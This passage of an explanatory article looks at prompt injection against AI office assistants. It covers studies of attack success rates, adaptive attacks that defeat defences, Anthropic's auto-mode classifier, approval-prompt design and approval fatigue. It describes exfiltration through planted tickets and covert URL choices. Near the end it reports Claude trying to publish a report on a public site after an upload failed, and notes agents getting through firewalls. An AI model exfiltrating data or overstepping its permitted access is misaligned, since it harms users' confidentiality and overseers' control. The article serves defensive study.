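In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, including the ones people use for office work. Anthropic's published figures for auto mode cover only Claude Code.

Some of the protection may not carry over to Ana's assistant. A classifier that never sees tool results would not have seen the acquisition memo. If the hijacked assistant requested an `offers.example` address containing `412`, the classifier could flag the unfamiliar website but couldn't identify 412 as the offer price. Secrets in code are often easier to recognise because passwords and access keys have distinctive formats. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, but this helps mainly with programming.

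Other tests suggest that agents outside programming are easier to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from late 2025. Attacks succeeded 4.82 percent of the time against agents using tools for tasks such as shopping and finance, and 2.51 percent of the time against programming agents. The gap was much smaller for the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5.

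*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes tasks involving legal filings and privileged messages, which are closer to Ana's work. Planted instructions succeeded 58.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates are out of date, but the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the model a company chooses.

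### Attackers who adapt

Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. One independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above the 17 percent that Anthropic had reported. A major reason was that auto mode lets edits to a project's own files skip the classifier.

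Willison made his main objection before these figures appeared, in a September 2025 response to an article in The Economist. The article compared AI developers with Victorian engineers, who overbuilt bridges because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison thinks the comparison fails for security, where "99% is a failing grade". Weak iron fails by chance, but an attacker looks for the 1 percent of attacks that work and reuses them.

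In the competition, only 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but Dziemian and colleagues report that attackers eventually broke 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, so these rates are an upper estimate. The customer who wrote the hostile ticket can't see Ana's conversation, but if anyone can buy access to the company's model, he can practise on his own copy of the setup.

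Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested what happens when attackers design their attack around a particular defence. They repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and improved the best candidates, using automated search, training or human volunteers. They broke all 12 defences they tried, most of them more than 90 percent of the time:

| Defence | Success with fixed attacks | Success with adapted attacks |
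|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% |

Nasr and colleagues found that three of the four detectors they tested failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 percent of the time. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Every defence in the study depended on how a model responded to text, so the results don't apply to a domain list or to code that removes a tool.

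The scores also apply only to defences available in 2025. Nasr and colleagues found that training against a fixed collection of attacks did not protect models from new ones, and developers have since begun training against attackers that learn. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained alongside the models it attacked. The attacking model could change one document or tool result, watch how the target responded and try again. Its attacks reliably succeeded against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6.

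Wallace and colleagues report high robustness for GPT-5.6 but write that robustness "remains far from solved". The Trajectory Labs evaluation supports their caution. Attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83 percent with Codex's automatic review on. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, paid for the evaluation, which did not include the safeguards in OpenAI's browser tools.

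Public tests that adapt attacks to the newest models are still scarce. Apollo's work with Anthropic is one, and the 7 percent miss rate comes from attacks meant to expose the classifier's weaknesses. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports another, in which Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Opus 5 in auto mode and succeeded in 60 to 80 percent of runs. He tested three variants, with only five runs of each. Willison (2026) later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never mistook the website's text for instructions. But the attack still succeeded against the whole system, and the results of the 720 earlier attempts had given no reason to expect that.

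### OpenAI's second line of defence

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) assumes that some attacks will deceive the model. It compares an agent with a customer-service employee who can issue refunds. The employer trains staff to spot dishonest customers, but also limits how much they can refund, because training won't prevent every mistake.

OpenAI applies both measures to ChatGPT. The model is trained to refuse, and does so in most of the attacks OpenAI knows of. For the rest, OpenAI checks web addresses against a public index and either blocks the request or shows the user what information would be sent and asks for confirmation. Lockdown Mode adds stricter limits for people who need them.

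OpenAI also says it doesn't rely on filters that inspect incoming text, because the most effective attacks now resemble ordinary deception. A filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context. In a 2025 example, an email posing as a follow-up about restructuring materials fooled ChatGPT in half of the tests that used a particular user request.

Anthropic's position is closer to this than its headline figures suggest. It tells the classifier never to approve sending private code or secrets outside, whatever the user wants, although the classifier still has to recognise when an action would do so. Anthropic also says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. According to Rehberger's paraphrase, the company told him that auto mode was a convenience feature and not a security guarantee. They still disagree about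 how much access an agent should have when a classifier is the only safeguard between it and the internet. Rehberger and Willison would restrict the agent's network access first.

### What an approval prompt has to show

If a company does ask Ana to approve a request, "Allow the assistant to open a web page?" gives her nothing to judge. She needs to see where the request is going, exactly what it contains and what prompted it:

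```
The assistant wants to send a web request.

Destination   offers.example (not on the company's list)
Data sent     "412"
Also found in Acquisition memo (readers: Ana, finance chief)
Your request  Summarise the offer and this customer's complaints
Read since    A support ticket written by an outsider

Refuse        Send this request once
```

Ordinary code should fill in every line of the prompt, because a hijacked model could describe the request as a routine check. The approval should cover only this address, and the software has to ask again if the address changes. The software usually can't identify which text caused the request, so it lists the untrusted text the assistant has read since Ana's question. The prompt also can't reveal data that the model has disguised. For example, if the assistant signals the price by choosing between two harmless-looking pages, the prompt will look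 harmless too.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much such details help. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks to send that. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks normal, so the problem is visible only to someone who knows how the agent made the file. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

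| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, which linked the pending action to the earlier events behind it, may have helped further, but the study was too small to confirm this. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

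Hossain and colleagues also tested letting the monitor that supplies this information block actions without asking anyone. Two small agents carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs without the monitor, and in 6 and 7 with it. The monitor also prevented a few legitimate tasks, and far more when its record of the agent's actions was incomplete.

### Why frequent prompts lose value

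People who see repeated prompts learn to click "allow". In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they pay more attention to occasional, substantial decisions.

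Some people stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish. A product that learns from Ana's clicks could therefore keep applying decisions she made while tired.

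People outside software also approve actions they never requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. When the assistant asked about every action, participants approved 40 percent of those seven. Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81 percent of the rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67 percent of the actions that went beyond the task.

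Yan's participants were much more careful than Anthropic's testers, who refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The studies differed in their tasks, their participants and the proportion of bad requests. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were out of bounds, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among routine prompts. An attack on Ana would also be rare, so Anthropic's experiment is probably the better guide to how attentive she would be, even though Yan's participants are more like her.

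An attacker could also tire reviewers on purpose, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks. A hostile ticket might lead the assistant to request 30 harmless pages before the one that carries the price. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to show that asking about more actions can be less safe than asking about fewer. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment on people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

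Enforced limits make the remaining prompts more useful. If `fetch_url` opens listed sites without a prompt and blocks any request that contains text from the memo, Ana sees a prompt only when a task needs a new site. She could also approve the list of sites for her investigation before the assistant reads anything.

### Agents that get around limits by themselves

An agent can exceed its limits with no attacker involved. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. The agent was trying to finish its task, so training it to ignore strangers' instructions would not have helped. In 2026 Willison remarked that the newest models are effective at finding ways through firewalls when they treat their instructions as legitimate.

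A limit therefore has to work even when the model is looking for a way around it. The company should enforce the list of permitted sites on the machine that runs `fetch_url` or in the network around it, and the assistant's credentials should not allow it to change the settings there. An instruction in the prompt is not enough, and neither is a list in a file that the assistant can edit. Every other tool that can reach the internet needs the same restriction, or the assistant may use one of those when `fetch_url` is blocked from a site.
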